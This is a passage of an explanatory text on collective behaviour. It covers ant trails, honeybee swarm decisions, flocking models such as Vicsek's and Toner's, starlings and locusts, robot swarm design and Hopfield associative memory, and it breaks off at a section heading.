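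The same feedback traps a colony if the short branch opens later. If 100 ants have already used the long branch and none the short one, the rule gives the next ant a probability of 20²/(120² + 20²), or about 0.03, of trying the short one. In most such trials with Argentine ants, the majority stayed on the long branch. Evaporation may not free them, because they keep renewing the trail. Bonabeau and colleagues describe how another species, *Lasius niger*, can do better because its ants also use individual memory. An ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to its goal, and turns back.

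Ant colony optimization is a family of algorithms based on these trails. One use is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Simulated ants build tours one city at a time, and are more likely to choose links with more artificial pheromone. They typically add pheromone only after finishing a tour, and add more for a shorter one, so the program favours short tours directly instead of relying on which ant gets back first. Some pheromone evaporates as the program runs. Dorigo and colleagues explain that evaporation and random choices keep the search from settling too early on a mediocre tour that gained pheromone early by chance.

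### A swarm chooses a nest

Honeybees face a similar problem when a colony divides. A swarm of perhaps 10,000 bees leaves with the old queen and hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a suitable hollow. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, and colleagues worked out much of how the swarm decides.

A scout that finds a good cavity returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance that indicates the cavity's direction and distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site, so better sites attract more recruits. The recruits inspect the site before they dance for it. A scout dances less after each trip and eventually stops, so support for a site fades unless new scouts keep confirming it. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones, and four swarms chose the good one.

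Two equally good sites could leave the swarm divided. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honey Bee Swarms* (2012), Seeley and colleagues set out two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. They found that dancers received stop signals, each a head-butt with a short beep, mainly from scouts that had visited the other box. Dancers that receive enough of these signals stop dancing.

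A model shows how this breaks a tie. Let a and b be the fractions of scouts committed to each site and u the fraction still uncommitted. Then a changes at the rate

gu + rau − la − sab,

where the terms stand for discovery, recruitment, abandonment and stop signals from the other side. The equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference a − b changes at the rate (ru − l)(a − b). It therefore grows only when u is above l/r.

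For example, with g = 0.1, r = 2, l = 0.5 and no stop signals, the scouts settle at 39% for each site and 22% uncommitted. The uncommitted share is below the 25% threshold, so any lead shrinks and the deadlock lasts. With s = 1, an even split would leave 36% uncommitted, so a small lead grows until about 71% of the scouts support one site and about 4% the other. For these values, the deadlock breaks above s = 0.18. Stop signals break it by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the side with more dancers recruits more of them. The signals affect both sides equally, so they don't change the lead directly.

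In 2013, Darren Pais and colleagues studied a version of this model in which the rates depend on site quality, and showed that a swarm needs less stop signalling to break a tie between better sites. The swarm can therefore stay undecided between two poor sites, which gives its scouts time to find a better one, and still choose promptly between two good ones.

The swarm can prepare to leave before all the dancers agree. When roughly 20 to 30 scouts are at a site together, they return and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. This number is a quorum, the level of support that triggers action. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested the idea by placing five good boxes close together, which spread the scouts among them. Piping and take-off came later than with a single box, as expected if scouts wait for a quorum.

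A higher quorum makes the choice slower but more accurate. Suppose scouts arrive one at a time and each independently goes to the better of two sites with probability 0.6. With a quorum of one, the better site wins 60% of the time. With a quorum of five it wins 73% of the time, and with a quorum of 20 about 90%, but the decision can then take up to 39 arrivals. This gain comes only from combining independent choices. Real scouts recruit others, so an early mistake can spread, though recruits limit this by inspecting the site themselves.

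### Ants and people with the same load

Tabea Dreyer, Ofer Feinerman and colleagues compared groups of ants with groups of people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, published in PNAS at the end of 2024. Each group had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers separated by walls with narrow openings. The load fits through only after the right sequence of turns, and pulling it straight towards the exit can leave it stuck. The researchers built the puzzle in different sizes to suit ants and people.

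Longhorn crazy ants, which often carry large pieces of food together, attempted the task alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80. People attempted it alone, in groups of 6 to 9 and in groups of 26. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions.

Large groups of ants did better than small groups and single ants. No ant understands the puzzle, but ants that carry a load together tend to pull in the direction it is already moving. This positive feedback resembles the alignment of spins in a magnet. In a large group, one ant's change of direction has little effect, so the load keeps its course for longer. When the load meets a wall, it tends to slide along the wall and reach an opening, whereas a small group more often wanders back. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory held in the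 group's common direction of movement.

People did better than ants on average because they could see the layout and ignore many useless moves. But groups of people had no comparable advantage over individuals, and those who could not communicate did worse than people working alone. A person working alone who sees that the load must first move away from the exit can act on this, but in a silent group the others may pull the opposite way. Silent groups agreed more easily on heading for the exit because it was the obvious plan and the easiest for everyone to guess, even though it was often wrong.

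Comparing group sizes within each species gives stronger evidence than comparing the two species, since ants and people differ in far more than their ability to talk. The result also depends on the task. Persistent movement helps when sliding along a wall leads to an opening, but would help much less in a maze where the walls led the load into dead ends.

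## Flocks and swarms: moving with one's neighbours

Birds in a flock have no shared load to keep them on course, as the ants did, so each has to respond to the birds around it. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, published a program that animated a flock without a script for each bird's path. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules:

- Steer away from neighbours that are too close.
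- Match the speed and direction of nearby neighbours.
- Steer towards the average position of nearby neighbours.

The first rule prevents collisions, the second gives the boids a common direction, and the third keeps them together. Many later models use the same three rules in different forms. In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007) complained that there was a model for every way of combining these rules, but hardly any measurements to choose between the models.

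### The Vicsek model

Physicists wanted to know how little a common direction requires. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only the matching of direction. Their particles are points that move at a constant speed on a square, and a particle that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. At each time step, every particle does the following:

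1. It finds all the particles within a distance r, including itself.
2. It takes the average of their directions.
3. It adds a random error between −η/2 and +η/2.
4. It moves a distance v in the resulting direction.

To average the directions, the program treats each as an arrow of length 1, adds the arrows and takes the direction of the sum. Directions of 350° and 10° therefore average to 0°, not 180°.

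The order parameter is the speed of the whole group divided by the speed of one particle,

v_a = |Σ **v**ᵢ| / (Nv),

where **v**ᵢ is the velocity of particle i and N is the number of particles. It equals 1 when all the particles move the same way. For 300 particles with random directions it is typically about 0.05, and it approaches zero as the number grows.

The noise η and the density of particles are both control parameters. If η is 2 radians, a typical error is about 33°. Errors to the left and right partly cancel, so the average direction of ten particles that were heading the same way is off by only about 10°. Crowding therefore helps the particles align. When Vicsek and colleagues put 300 particles in a large box with little noise, small groups formed and moved in different directions. In a small box with the same noise, all the particles ended up moving together. With r as the unit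 of length and a density of 0.4, a common direction appeared once η fell below about 2.9, which still allows errors of up to 83° either way. The rule favours no direction, so the emergence of a common one is a case of broken symmetry.

### From a smooth transition to an abrupt one

In these simulations the order parameter rose smoothly from zero as the noise fell, in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45, where η_c is the threshold. A magnet's magnetisation grows in a similar way as it cools below its critical temperature. But the largest simulations had only 10,000 particles.

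Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004), simulated up to about 131,000 particles and found that the order parameter jumps. Near the threshold, their groups spent most of their time either clearly ordered or clearly disordered. At a smooth transition, the order parameter would have a single most likely value that shrank gradually to zero.

The jump occurs because the particles can move, unlike fixed spins. Particles that move the same way stay together and sweep up others as they travel. The denser group averages out its errors better, which keeps it aligned. In a large box, this feedback produces dense bands that travel through a thin, disordered background. A small box has no room for these bands to form, so the transition looks smooth.

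The dispute went on for some years. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007) answered challenges to the abrupt transition with a fuller study, while *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) still found a smooth one with 131,044 slow-moving particles. Physicists now accept that order develops in two steps, much as a vapour condenses. As noise falls or density rises, a disordered "gas" first becomes a mixture of gas and bands, and then a uniform flock, the "liquid". Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, simulated hundreds of millions of particles and found that the intermediate stage has two parts, one with only bands and gas, and another with large areas of liquid alongside bands that cross one another.

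### Why walking is easier than pointing

Whether abrupt or smooth, the transition was surprising because the Mermin–Wagner theorem seemed to forbid it. Under the theorem, spins that can turn freely within a plane cannot keep a common direction in two dimensions at any temperature above zero, if their interactions are short-ranged and the system is in thermal equilibrium. The theorem does not cover spins that can only point up or down, which do become ordered on a square lattice. Vicsek's particles become freely turning spins if their speed v is zero.

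Toner (2018), in *Why walking is easier than pointing*, imagines a million people on a flat plain in fog, each able to see only a few neighbours. By copying their neighbours, they can all manage to walk in the same direction, but they cannot all point in the same direction unless they make no errors at all.

Toner explains this by counting errors. Suppose each person who points repeatedly adopts the average direction of the neighbours and adds a small error. The neighbours partly copy the error, so it diffuses through the crowd, reaching a distance proportional to √t after t steps. On a plain, the number of people within that distance is proportional to t. Each of them has also made t errors, so together they have made about t². These errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √(t²) = t. Dividing this by the number of people gives an average error that does not shrink with time. A more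 careful calculation shows that it grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so people far apart end up pointing in unrelated directions.

Walkers change neighbours. A group whose direction is off by a small angle θ drifts sideways through the crowd, and after t steps it has drifted a distance w proportional to θt. Along the direction of travel, errors still spread only as √t, so the number of people who share them, N, is proportional to w√t. These people have made Nt errors, which gives an average error of

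θ ∝ √(Nt)/N = √(t/N).

Solving the three relations together gives the right-hand column below.

| After t steps | Pointing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance an error has spread | t^(1/2) | t^(5/6) |
| People who share it | t | t^(4/3) |
| Average error in direction | Does not shrink | Shrinks as t^(−1/6) |

The average error of the walkers shrinks, so they can keep a common direction across a crowd of any size. Toner and Tu, in *Flocks, herds, and schools*, describe this as a kind of negative feedback, in which larger differences in direction make parts of the flock mix faster, and the mixing reduces those differences. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only to systems in thermal equilibrium, and self-propelled walkers are not in equilibrium.

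The exact powers of t are less certain than the mechanism. Tu and Toner first derived the equivalent exponents in *How birds fly together* (1995), but Toner later found that the equations had left out several terms that could change them. The flock would still keep a common direction with those terms included. *A new universality class describes Vicsek's flocking phase in physical dimensions* (2024) reports exponents from large simulations that differ significantly from the 1995 values. A revised theory in *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks* (2024) agrees with the simulations.

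Strong noise can still destroy an ordered flock. Duan and colleagues inserted a small block of particles that moved against the rest. Above a certain noise level, the block grew into a droplet that kept expanding at a constant speed; below that level, it died out. *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (Granek, Chaté and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the front of the droplet, where opposing streams meet. Particles there can turn sideways, and if the noise is weak, this sideways motion builds up quickly enough to break up the droplet before its front moves on. Particles that can only move forwards or backwards along one line cannot turn sideways, so their droplets always grow and the flock never stays ordered. In two-dimensional magnets, by contrast, only spins restricted to up and down can keep a common direction.

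### What starlings do

Starlings gather over their roost near Rome's Termini station on winter evenings. Ballerini and colleagues photographed them with several cameras at once and reconstructed ten flocks of up to 2,600 birds in three dimensions. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom straight ahead or behind. This pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour, and beyond the sixth or seventh, neighbours are spread evenly in all directions, as they would be if the birds ignored each other. Ballerini and colleagues concluded that each bird interacts with about six or seven others.

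The measured number of neighbours each starling responded to was roughly the same in dense and sparse flocks, so the distance over which it responded grew with the spacing between birds. Vicsek's particles, by contrast, respond to every neighbour within a fixed distance. Nearest neighbours were on average 0.68 metres apart in the densest flock and 1.51 metres apart in the sparsest, so a fixed distance would have included about ten times as many birds in the densest flock as in the sparsest.

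Responding to a fixed number of neighbours may help starlings survive attacks. Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator's attack on two-dimensional flocks. Flocks whose members responded to neighbours within a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces, whereas those whose members responded to a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole. A straggler can be out of range of every other bird, but it always has six or seven nearest neighbours. The measured positions of real starlings are good evidence of which birds a starling responds to, but much weaker evidence of how it responds, because birds could end up in those positions either by copying each other's direction or by chasing each other.

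*Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* (Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2009) reports evidence that starling flocks do not get their order from each bird independently following one leader. In the 24 flocks studied, which had 122 to 4,268 birds, the order parameter averaged 0.96, so the birds flew almost parallel. The researchers subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's velocity and studied the small deviations that remained. These deviations would be unrelated if every bird followed a leader independently, but birds deviated together across regions that contained far more than seven birds. Just two such regions filled a whole flock, whatever its size. Subtracting the average guarantees that some birds deviate one way and some the other, but it does not explain why there were only two regions. Two birds 10 metres apart in a flock 100 metres wide were about as strongly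 correlated as two birds 1 metre apart in a flock 10 metres wide.

Cavagna and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next but the phrase can travel much further. They suggest that the long-range correlations let an entire flock react when a few birds notice a falcon. But the birds' rule can't be inferred from correlations alone. No direction of flight is special, so a large part of a flock can turn together with little resistance. Broken symmetry may therefore be enough to explain why directions are correlated. *Colloquium* (2017) points out that it can't explain why speeds are correlated too, since a bird does have a preferred speed.

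Cavagna and colleagues proposed that flocks are close to a critical point, where correlations extend over very long distances. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) points out that a group near the threshold of an ordinary ordering transition should be much less orderly than these flocks. It proposes another rule, under which each bird barely corrects small departures from its normal speed but strongly corrects large ones.

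### Locusts that do not copy direction

Young desert locusts cannot fly, and they march in huge bands. In 2006 Buhl and colleagues reported that locusts in a ring-shaped arena began to march in a common direction once they were crowded enough, as the Vicsek model predicts. However, crowded groups tend to be orderly, so the experiment could not separate the effect of having many neighbours from the effect of having neighbours that move in the same direction.

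Couzin returned to the problem with Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (*Science*, 2025). They began with wild bands in Kenya. Locusts with clipped antennae, which could not smell, still marched with the band. Locusts whose eyes were painted over wandered off in random directions even when marching neighbours bumped into them, so the insects need vision to stay on course.

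In the laboratory, the researchers let one real locust at a time walk freely among virtual ones. They independently varied the virtual band's density, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, and its order, from none to perfect. In 421 trials, real locusts followed the band more closely when it was more orderly, but density made no significant difference. Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed the 2006 data, allowing for the statistical effects of group size, and no longer found that order depended on density.

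Another experiment tested whether locusts copy their neighbours' direction at all. The researchers placed a locust midway between two virtual bands marching side by side in the same direction. A locust that copied their direction would march along with them, because its attraction to the two sides would roughly cancel. The locusts mostly turned and headed straight for one band or the other.

Locusts reared alone turned with a pattern of moving dots at least as readily as locusts reared in a crowd, but only the crowd-reared ones marched with a virtual band. The marching locusts were therefore not simply following whatever moved across their field of view.

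Sayin and colleagues propose that a locust responds to where its neighbours are and ignores which way they are heading. In their model, a ring of nerve cells represents the directions around the animal, and each visible neighbour excites the cells for its own direction. Nearby cells on the ring reinforce one another, while cells further apart suppress one another. If two neighbours are close together, their excitation merges and the locust heads between them. If they are far apart, the excitation from one suppresses that from the other, and the locust heads for the first. In experiments, real locusts following two virtual ones switched from heading between them to heading for one of them as the gap widened, as the model predicts.

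This rule can produce a common direction because the neighbours are moving. A locust that keeps heading towards a neighbour walking away from it ends up walking the same way. In the experiments, a virtual band moving away in front of a locust was enough to make it march. Simulated groups that followed the ring model also developed highly ordered motion.

Alexandre Solon, a physicist at Sorbonne University, replied in *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*, an article in the magazine *Physics*, that nobody would expect the Vicsek model to describe such situations accurately. In Solon's view, the model describes universal properties and leaves out the details of any one animal. This is a fair defence of the model as physics, because Toner's equations depend only on symmetries and on the number of birds staying constant in flight. Adding attraction, a restricted field of view or a short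 memory changes the numbers in these equations but not their form.

The same argument makes it risky to infer the local rule from the pattern. A model can reproduce the large-scale result and still have the wrong rule, as with the stripes of fruit flies and zebrafish. This may not matter to an animator or an engineer with a swarm of robots, but a biologist who wants to know what a locust does has to change what one locust sees and watch how it moves. Solon's defence also covers less than it seems to, because the density threshold in the 2006 experiment was a claim about the group, and the reanalysis casts doubt on that claim too. The virtual-reality trials cannot settle whether a threshold exists, because the virtual locusts never responded to the real locust.

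Which rule locusts follow matters to anyone trying to stop a band. If they followed Vicsek's rule, killing enough of them would lower the density below the threshold, and the survivors would lose their common direction. But in virtual reality, locusts followed an orderly band even at one insect per square metre, which suggests that the survivors of a real band might keep marching.

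## Robot swarms: choosing local rules to get a wanted result

Biologists who study locusts infer the rule each insect follows from what the band does. Engineers who build robot swarms start with what they want the group to do, such as gather in one place or form a shape, and need a rule for the individual robot that will bring it about. This is the inverse problem of swarm design. It is easy to find out what a rule does by running it in a simulation, but nobody has a general method for finding a rule that produces a wanted result. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, point out that a designer cannot know in advance which robots will meet, or when.

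### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University reported that 1,024 robots had arranged themselves into shapes on a table. Each robot, called a Kilobot, is about 3 centimetres across and slides using two vibrating motors, which are cheap but imprecise. It exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 centimetres away. The strength of a message indicates how far away the sender is, but not in which direction.

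All the robots carry the same program and the same picture of the wanted shape. They start packed together, and a person places four specially programmed seed robots beside them to mark where the shape should go. The seeds send out a number, and each robot adds one before passing it on, so a robot's number gives its approximate distance from the seeds through the group. A robot compares its number with its neighbours' numbers to tell whether it is on the outer edge. Robots on the edge start moving at random times, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge of the group until they reach the seeds.

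The seeds also define a system of coordinates. A robot that has its own coordinates broadcasts them, and a newcomer uses its distances from at least three such robots to calculate where it is. Suppose that neighbours at (0, 0) and (6, 0), measured in centimetres, are both 5 centimetres away. Then

x² + y² = 25 and (x − 6)² + y² = 25.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 3, so y is either 4 or −4. A third neighbour at (0, 6) would be 3.6 centimetres away if y is 4 and 10.4 centimetres away if y is −4, so measuring that distance shows which value is correct. The three neighbours must not lie on one line, because the third would then be equally far from both candidate points.

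Once a robot has coordinates, it can check them against the picture. It keeps following the edge until it has entered the shape, and stops when it is about to leave again or when it is next to a stationary robot with the same distance number. The shape therefore grows in layers. Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal proved that this method can form any shape without holes, subject to some restrictions.

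The full swarm formed two different shapes, each in about 12 hours. Eleven trials with fewer robots also succeeded, and nobody had to recharge or reprogram a robot during any of them. The shapes were slightly warped because errors in one robot's position affected the robots that used it as a reference.

Rare faults matter much more in a large swarm. If each robot had a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming during a run, the chance of at least one jam would be 1% in a swarm of 10 but 64% in a swarm of 1,024. One jammed robot can block all those behind it. A Kilobot has no sensor that detects a jam or a push from another robot, but it can infer either from predictable changes in its measured distances from its neighbours. A jammed robot can then restart its motors or signal others to go round it, and a pushed robot can recalculate its position.

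The experiments also produced behaviour that nobody had designed. Queues formed behind slow robots, as in road traffic. Moving robots sometimes knocked stationary ones out of place. This left sharp corners in the starting group, and the corners caused more collisions. This positive feedback gave the group a ragged outline that idealised models had not predicted.

### Letting a computer search for the rule

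The Kilobot program depended on people finding a good way to divide the task. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) report that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to design one new behaviour. Several other methods leave more of the design work to a computer.

| Method | What people supply | What comes out | Results on real robots |
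|---|---|---|---|
| Design by hand | A way to divide up the task | A program that people can read, sometimes with a proof | The Kilobots succeeded, with extra rules for handling faults |
| Artificial evolution | A score for the group and a simulator | The weights of a neural network | Large loss; barely better than moving at random |
| Automatic assembly | A score, a simulator and a set of ready-made behaviours | A combination of behaviours, with conditions for switching between them | Smaller loss |
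| Minimal surprise | Sensors, possible actions and an environment | One network that acts and one that predicts | Simple behaviour, evolved on the robots themselves |

Hasselmann and colleagues compared artificial evolution with automatic assembly, using e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 centimetres across. The simplest evolutionary method, EvoStick, controls each robot with a neural network that turns 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, into two wheel speeds. The network has 50 weights, which set how strongly each input affects each wheel. EvoStick tries 100 sets of weights in simulation, keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats this many times.

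The assembly method, Chocolate, works with six behaviours, such as exploring, stopping and moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them. A search program chooses which behaviours and conditions to combine and adjusts their settings. For example, a robot could explore until the floor beneath it is black and then stop.

Nine evolutionary methods and Chocolate each designed controllers for five missions, using up to 200,000 simulation runs per design. In one mission, the score was the number of round trips that 20 robots made between food and a nest in three minutes. In simulation, the evolved networks generally did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate's and only marginally better than random movement. The more advanced evolutionary methods had no useful advantage over EvoStick.

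Engineers call this loss of performance between simulation and real robots the reality gap. Hasselmann and colleagues argue that evolution had adapted the networks to peculiarities of the simulator. For instance, simulated robots slid past one another and along walls, while real ones tended to get stuck. The simulator's inaccuracy alone cannot explain the gap, because robots that moved at random behaved almost the same in simulation and in reality. Chocolate can produce fewer different behaviours, so it is less able to exploit the simulator's peculiarities.

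Chocolate's success also comes partly from the people who wrote its behaviours. They wrote them without a particular mission in mind, but the missions used lights and black or white patches of floor, which Chocolate's behaviours and conditions already covered. A mission that required something else would need new behaviours or conditions. Evolution avoids this restriction, but the space it must search grows quickly as robots gain abilities. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, a network of the same simple type for e-pucks that coordinate through traces has 61 inputs, 7 outputs and 427 weights.

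### Rewarding accurate predictions

Even with these methods, somebody has to write a score for each task. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use one score for everything. Each robot has an actor network, which chooses its next move, and a predictor network, which forecasts its next sensor readings. The score is

F = average of (1 − |p − s|),

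where p is a predicted reading and s the actual one, and the average covers all robots, sensors and time steps. Evolution selects the two networks as a pair. A pair can score well because its predictions are good or because its actions make the robots' surroundings easy to predict.

Kaiser and Hamann simulated 100 robots on square grids of different sizes. Each robot had 14 sensors that showed whether nearby cells were occupied. Crowded robots mostly formed clumps, while robots with more space formed pairs and lines or spread out. In a line, every robot faces a neighbour that blocks its way, including the robots at the ends, which face inwards, so no robot moves and the sensor readings stay constant.

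The median best score was 0.93 on a grid of 29 by 29 cells and 0.71 on one of 15 by 15, but these scores are not directly comparable. If robots were scattered at random, a predictor that always forecast empty cells would score about 0.88 on the larger grid and about 0.56 on the smaller one. The evolved pairs therefore beat this baseline by more on the smaller grid, despite scoring lower there.

The method also partly solves the inverse problem, because a designer can specify what one robot should sense when the group has formed the wanted pattern. On a 20 by 20 grid, lines appeared in 25% of runs when the predictions were free to evolve. When Kaiser and Hamann fixed the predictions for the cells directly in front and behind to "occupied", lines appeared in 90% of runs. When they also fixed the other ten predictions to "empty", lines appeared in every run. This works only for patterns that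 can be identified from a robot's nearby surroundings. The patterns could also repair themselves. After Kaiser and Hamann removed 12 robots from one set of lines, 76 of the remaining 88 ended up in positions and directions that robots had held before the removal.

The test on real robots was much more modest. Four wheeled robots evolved their networks while driving among small wooden blocks, which avoided the reality gap by using no simulation. Four runs were completed, each lasting about 65 minutes, with a median score of 0.91. In three runs the robots ended up driving in circles, which clears the blocks away and leaves little to predict. In the fourth they drove backwards. The experiment showed that robots can improve their predictions in the real world, but it did not test whether they can form the patterns seen in simulation.

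### Temporary chains of command

A central planner avoids much of the difficulty of choosing local rules by assigning each robot its actions. But it needs reliable communication with every robot and can become overloaded, and the whole group depends on it. Zhu and colleagues combined central control with local rules by giving robots local rules for building a chain of command.

Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When groups meet, a brain can give up its position and let another group recruit it. Robots send sensor information up the hierarchy and instructions down it, but each communicates directly only with the robots immediately above and below it. If each robot supervised three others, an instruction from the brain would reach all 250 members of a swarm in at most five steps. A robot can briefly depart from its instructions to avoid an obstacle. If the brain fails, the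 nearest robot takes over with the same goals.

The researchers tested the system on five missions, including search and rescue, with real drones and e-pucks that had no global positioning or outside control. They tested swarms of up to 250 robots only in simulation. The results show that local rules can produce central control. Designers still have to find local rules that build and repair the hierarchy, but they can then program each mission largely through the brain.

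Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose starting from the other end, with a central planner that gives up control when conditions are bad. A warehouse, for example, could let robots in a congested area follow local rules while the planner continues to direct the rest. The system would compare two costs for each area:

- The cost of central control is its normal running cost plus a penalty for problems such as poor communication or an overloaded planner.
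- The cost of local control is the efficiency lost by using local rules plus the cost of bringing the robots back under the planner later.

Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming central control would stop the system from switching back and forth when the costs are nearly equal. Zhou and Hunt argue that central control is not an option for Kilobots, because planning centrally for a thousand robots is impractical. They also cite evidence that restricting communication can make a swarm adapt better, so a central planner with perfect communication would not necessarily be best at everything.

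Robots under local control can also be complex. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), two-armed robots learn to work together from demonstrations by groups of people. Each robot uses an onboard computer to process its own sensor data and choose its own actions, with limited communication between neighbours.

Other researchers map which settings of a rule produce which behaviour, much as a phase diagram shows when water is ice, liquid or vapour. An engineer can then use the map to choose settings. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), small wheeled robots reproduced most of the behaviours predicted by such a map, but circling together was stable over a narrower range of settings than in simulation. Most hardware tests are still small. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), for example, used 8 to 48 robots in simulation but only 8 real ones.

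### Can a designed result be emergent?

Engineers tend to call the drones in a light show a swarm, but biologists tend to disagree. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether the drones are a swarm depends on what the observer knows about how the display is produced. They imagine six objects moving steadily round a circle and give four explanations that all fit the observations.

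| What makes the objects circle | Type of emergence | Swarm? |
|---|---|---|
| They are parts of one rigid, rotating object | None | No |
| Outside forces carry each one round separately | Nominal | No |
| Each turns one way if it sees another ahead, and otherwise the other way | Weak | Yes |
| Each has a controller designed to keep it evenly spaced on a circle around a target | Weak | No |

Vega and Nowzari classify a system as a swarm only if it has several similar members that sense, act and influence one another, shows a recognisable group behaviour, and has no leader or outside control. They exclude the robots with the purpose-built controller because those robots already have instructions for making the circle.

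Chalmers's definition of weak emergence requires surprise, so under it a result is not emergent for a designer who planned it. On a stricter view, which Vega and Nowzari also describe, the behaviour of the whole is merely "resultant" if it is not conceptually new compared with the parts, however surprising it may be. On either view, the Kilobots' finished shape has little claim to be emergent, since every robot carried a picture of it from the start.

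As with animal stripes and marching locusts, the pattern alone does not identify its cause. But Vega and Nowzari's own formal definitions depend on whether each object's motion responds to the others, which is true or false regardless of what an observer knows. Experiments can often reveal which it is. If someone holds one object still, the others stop if they are parts of a rigid structure, continue as before if they are carried separately, and change course if they are robots that respond to one another. Moving the target then shows whether the robots have a controller that uses it.

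The exclusion of purpose-built controllers is also hard to defend. It seems to rule out the Kilobots, which Zhou and Hunt treat as the standard example of a very large swarm. A designer's intentions do not change how the robots interact, and the same program produced both the planned shape and the unplanned traffic jams.

It is better to compare designed swarms by where their patterns came from. The Kilobots' designers supplied the outline, and the robots interacted to work out their coordinates and fill it in. When Kaiser and Hamann left all the predictions free, neither the score nor the starting positions specified a line, so interaction contributed more to the lines that formed than to the Kilobots' outline.

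## Networks of simple neurons and of modules

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) asked whether memory could arise from many interacting neurons in the way that magnetic order arises from many interacting spins. He described a network of artificial neurons that can restore a damaged picture even though no neuron holds a copy of it, whereas every Kilobot carried a picture of the shape that the swarm had to form. The network is an associative memory, meaning that part of an item is enough to bring back the whole. For example, given the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory could return the full reference to a physics article.

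### A memory stored in connections

Each neuron i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but pointed out that the version with +1 and −1 can store more.) A pattern is a list of states, one for each of the N neurons. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how neurons i and j affect each other, and it depends on the stored patterns:

wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over all the patterns. A pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight if the two neurons have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if they differ. This follows an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together.

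The neurons then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its input,

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ,

over all the other neurons j. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its state if the total is zero. The rule is local because a neuron uses only the states of neurons connected to it, although in this network that means all the others.

Suppose that four neurons store the single pattern (+, +, −, −). The weight between neurons 1 and 2 is +1, and so is the weight between neurons 3 and 4. The other four weights are −1. Now flip the first neuron, so that the network starts at (−, +, −, −). The input to neuron 1 is

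(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3,

so it changes back to +1. The inputs to the other three neurons are +1, −1 and −1, which match their present states. Whatever the order of the updates, the network therefore repairs the error and then stops.

Hopfield proved that such a network always comes to rest by defining an energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum counts every pair of neurons twice. If neuron i changes its state by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −hᵢΔsᵢ. A neuron changes only to match the sign of its input, so hᵢ and Δsᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. In the example it falls from 0 to −6. The network has a limited number of states and cannot return to a higher energy, so it must eventually stop. Each resting state is an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from many starting points.

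The proof requires neuron i to affect neuron j exactly as strongly as j affects i, which is unlikely in a brain. So Hopfield also tested networks of 30 neurons with random weights that broke this symmetry. They usually still settled into one of a few states, though some alternated between two states or wandered within a small region.

The opposite pattern, (−, −, +, +), is also an attractor, because reversing every neuron leaves the energy unchanged. If the four neurons start at (−, −, −, −), two match the stored pattern and two match its opposite. Every neuron then receives an input of +1, so whichever updates first will switch to +. If neuron 1 or 2 updates first, the network ends at the stored pattern; if neuron 3 or 4 does, it ends at the opposite one. This is broken symmetry, with the order of updating determining the outcome as chance fluctuations do in a magnet.

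With one stored pattern, the network is a magnet with its spins relabelled. If each neuron is labelled "up" when it agrees with the pattern and "down" when it disagrees, every connection favours the same label for the two neurons it joins. The order parameter is the overlap m, the average of ξᵢsᵢ over all the neurons. It equals 1 when recall is perfect and is close to 0 when the network's state is unrelated to the pattern. Recall depends entirely on the connections, since with every weight at zero no neuron would ever change and the damage would remain.

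### How many patterns fit

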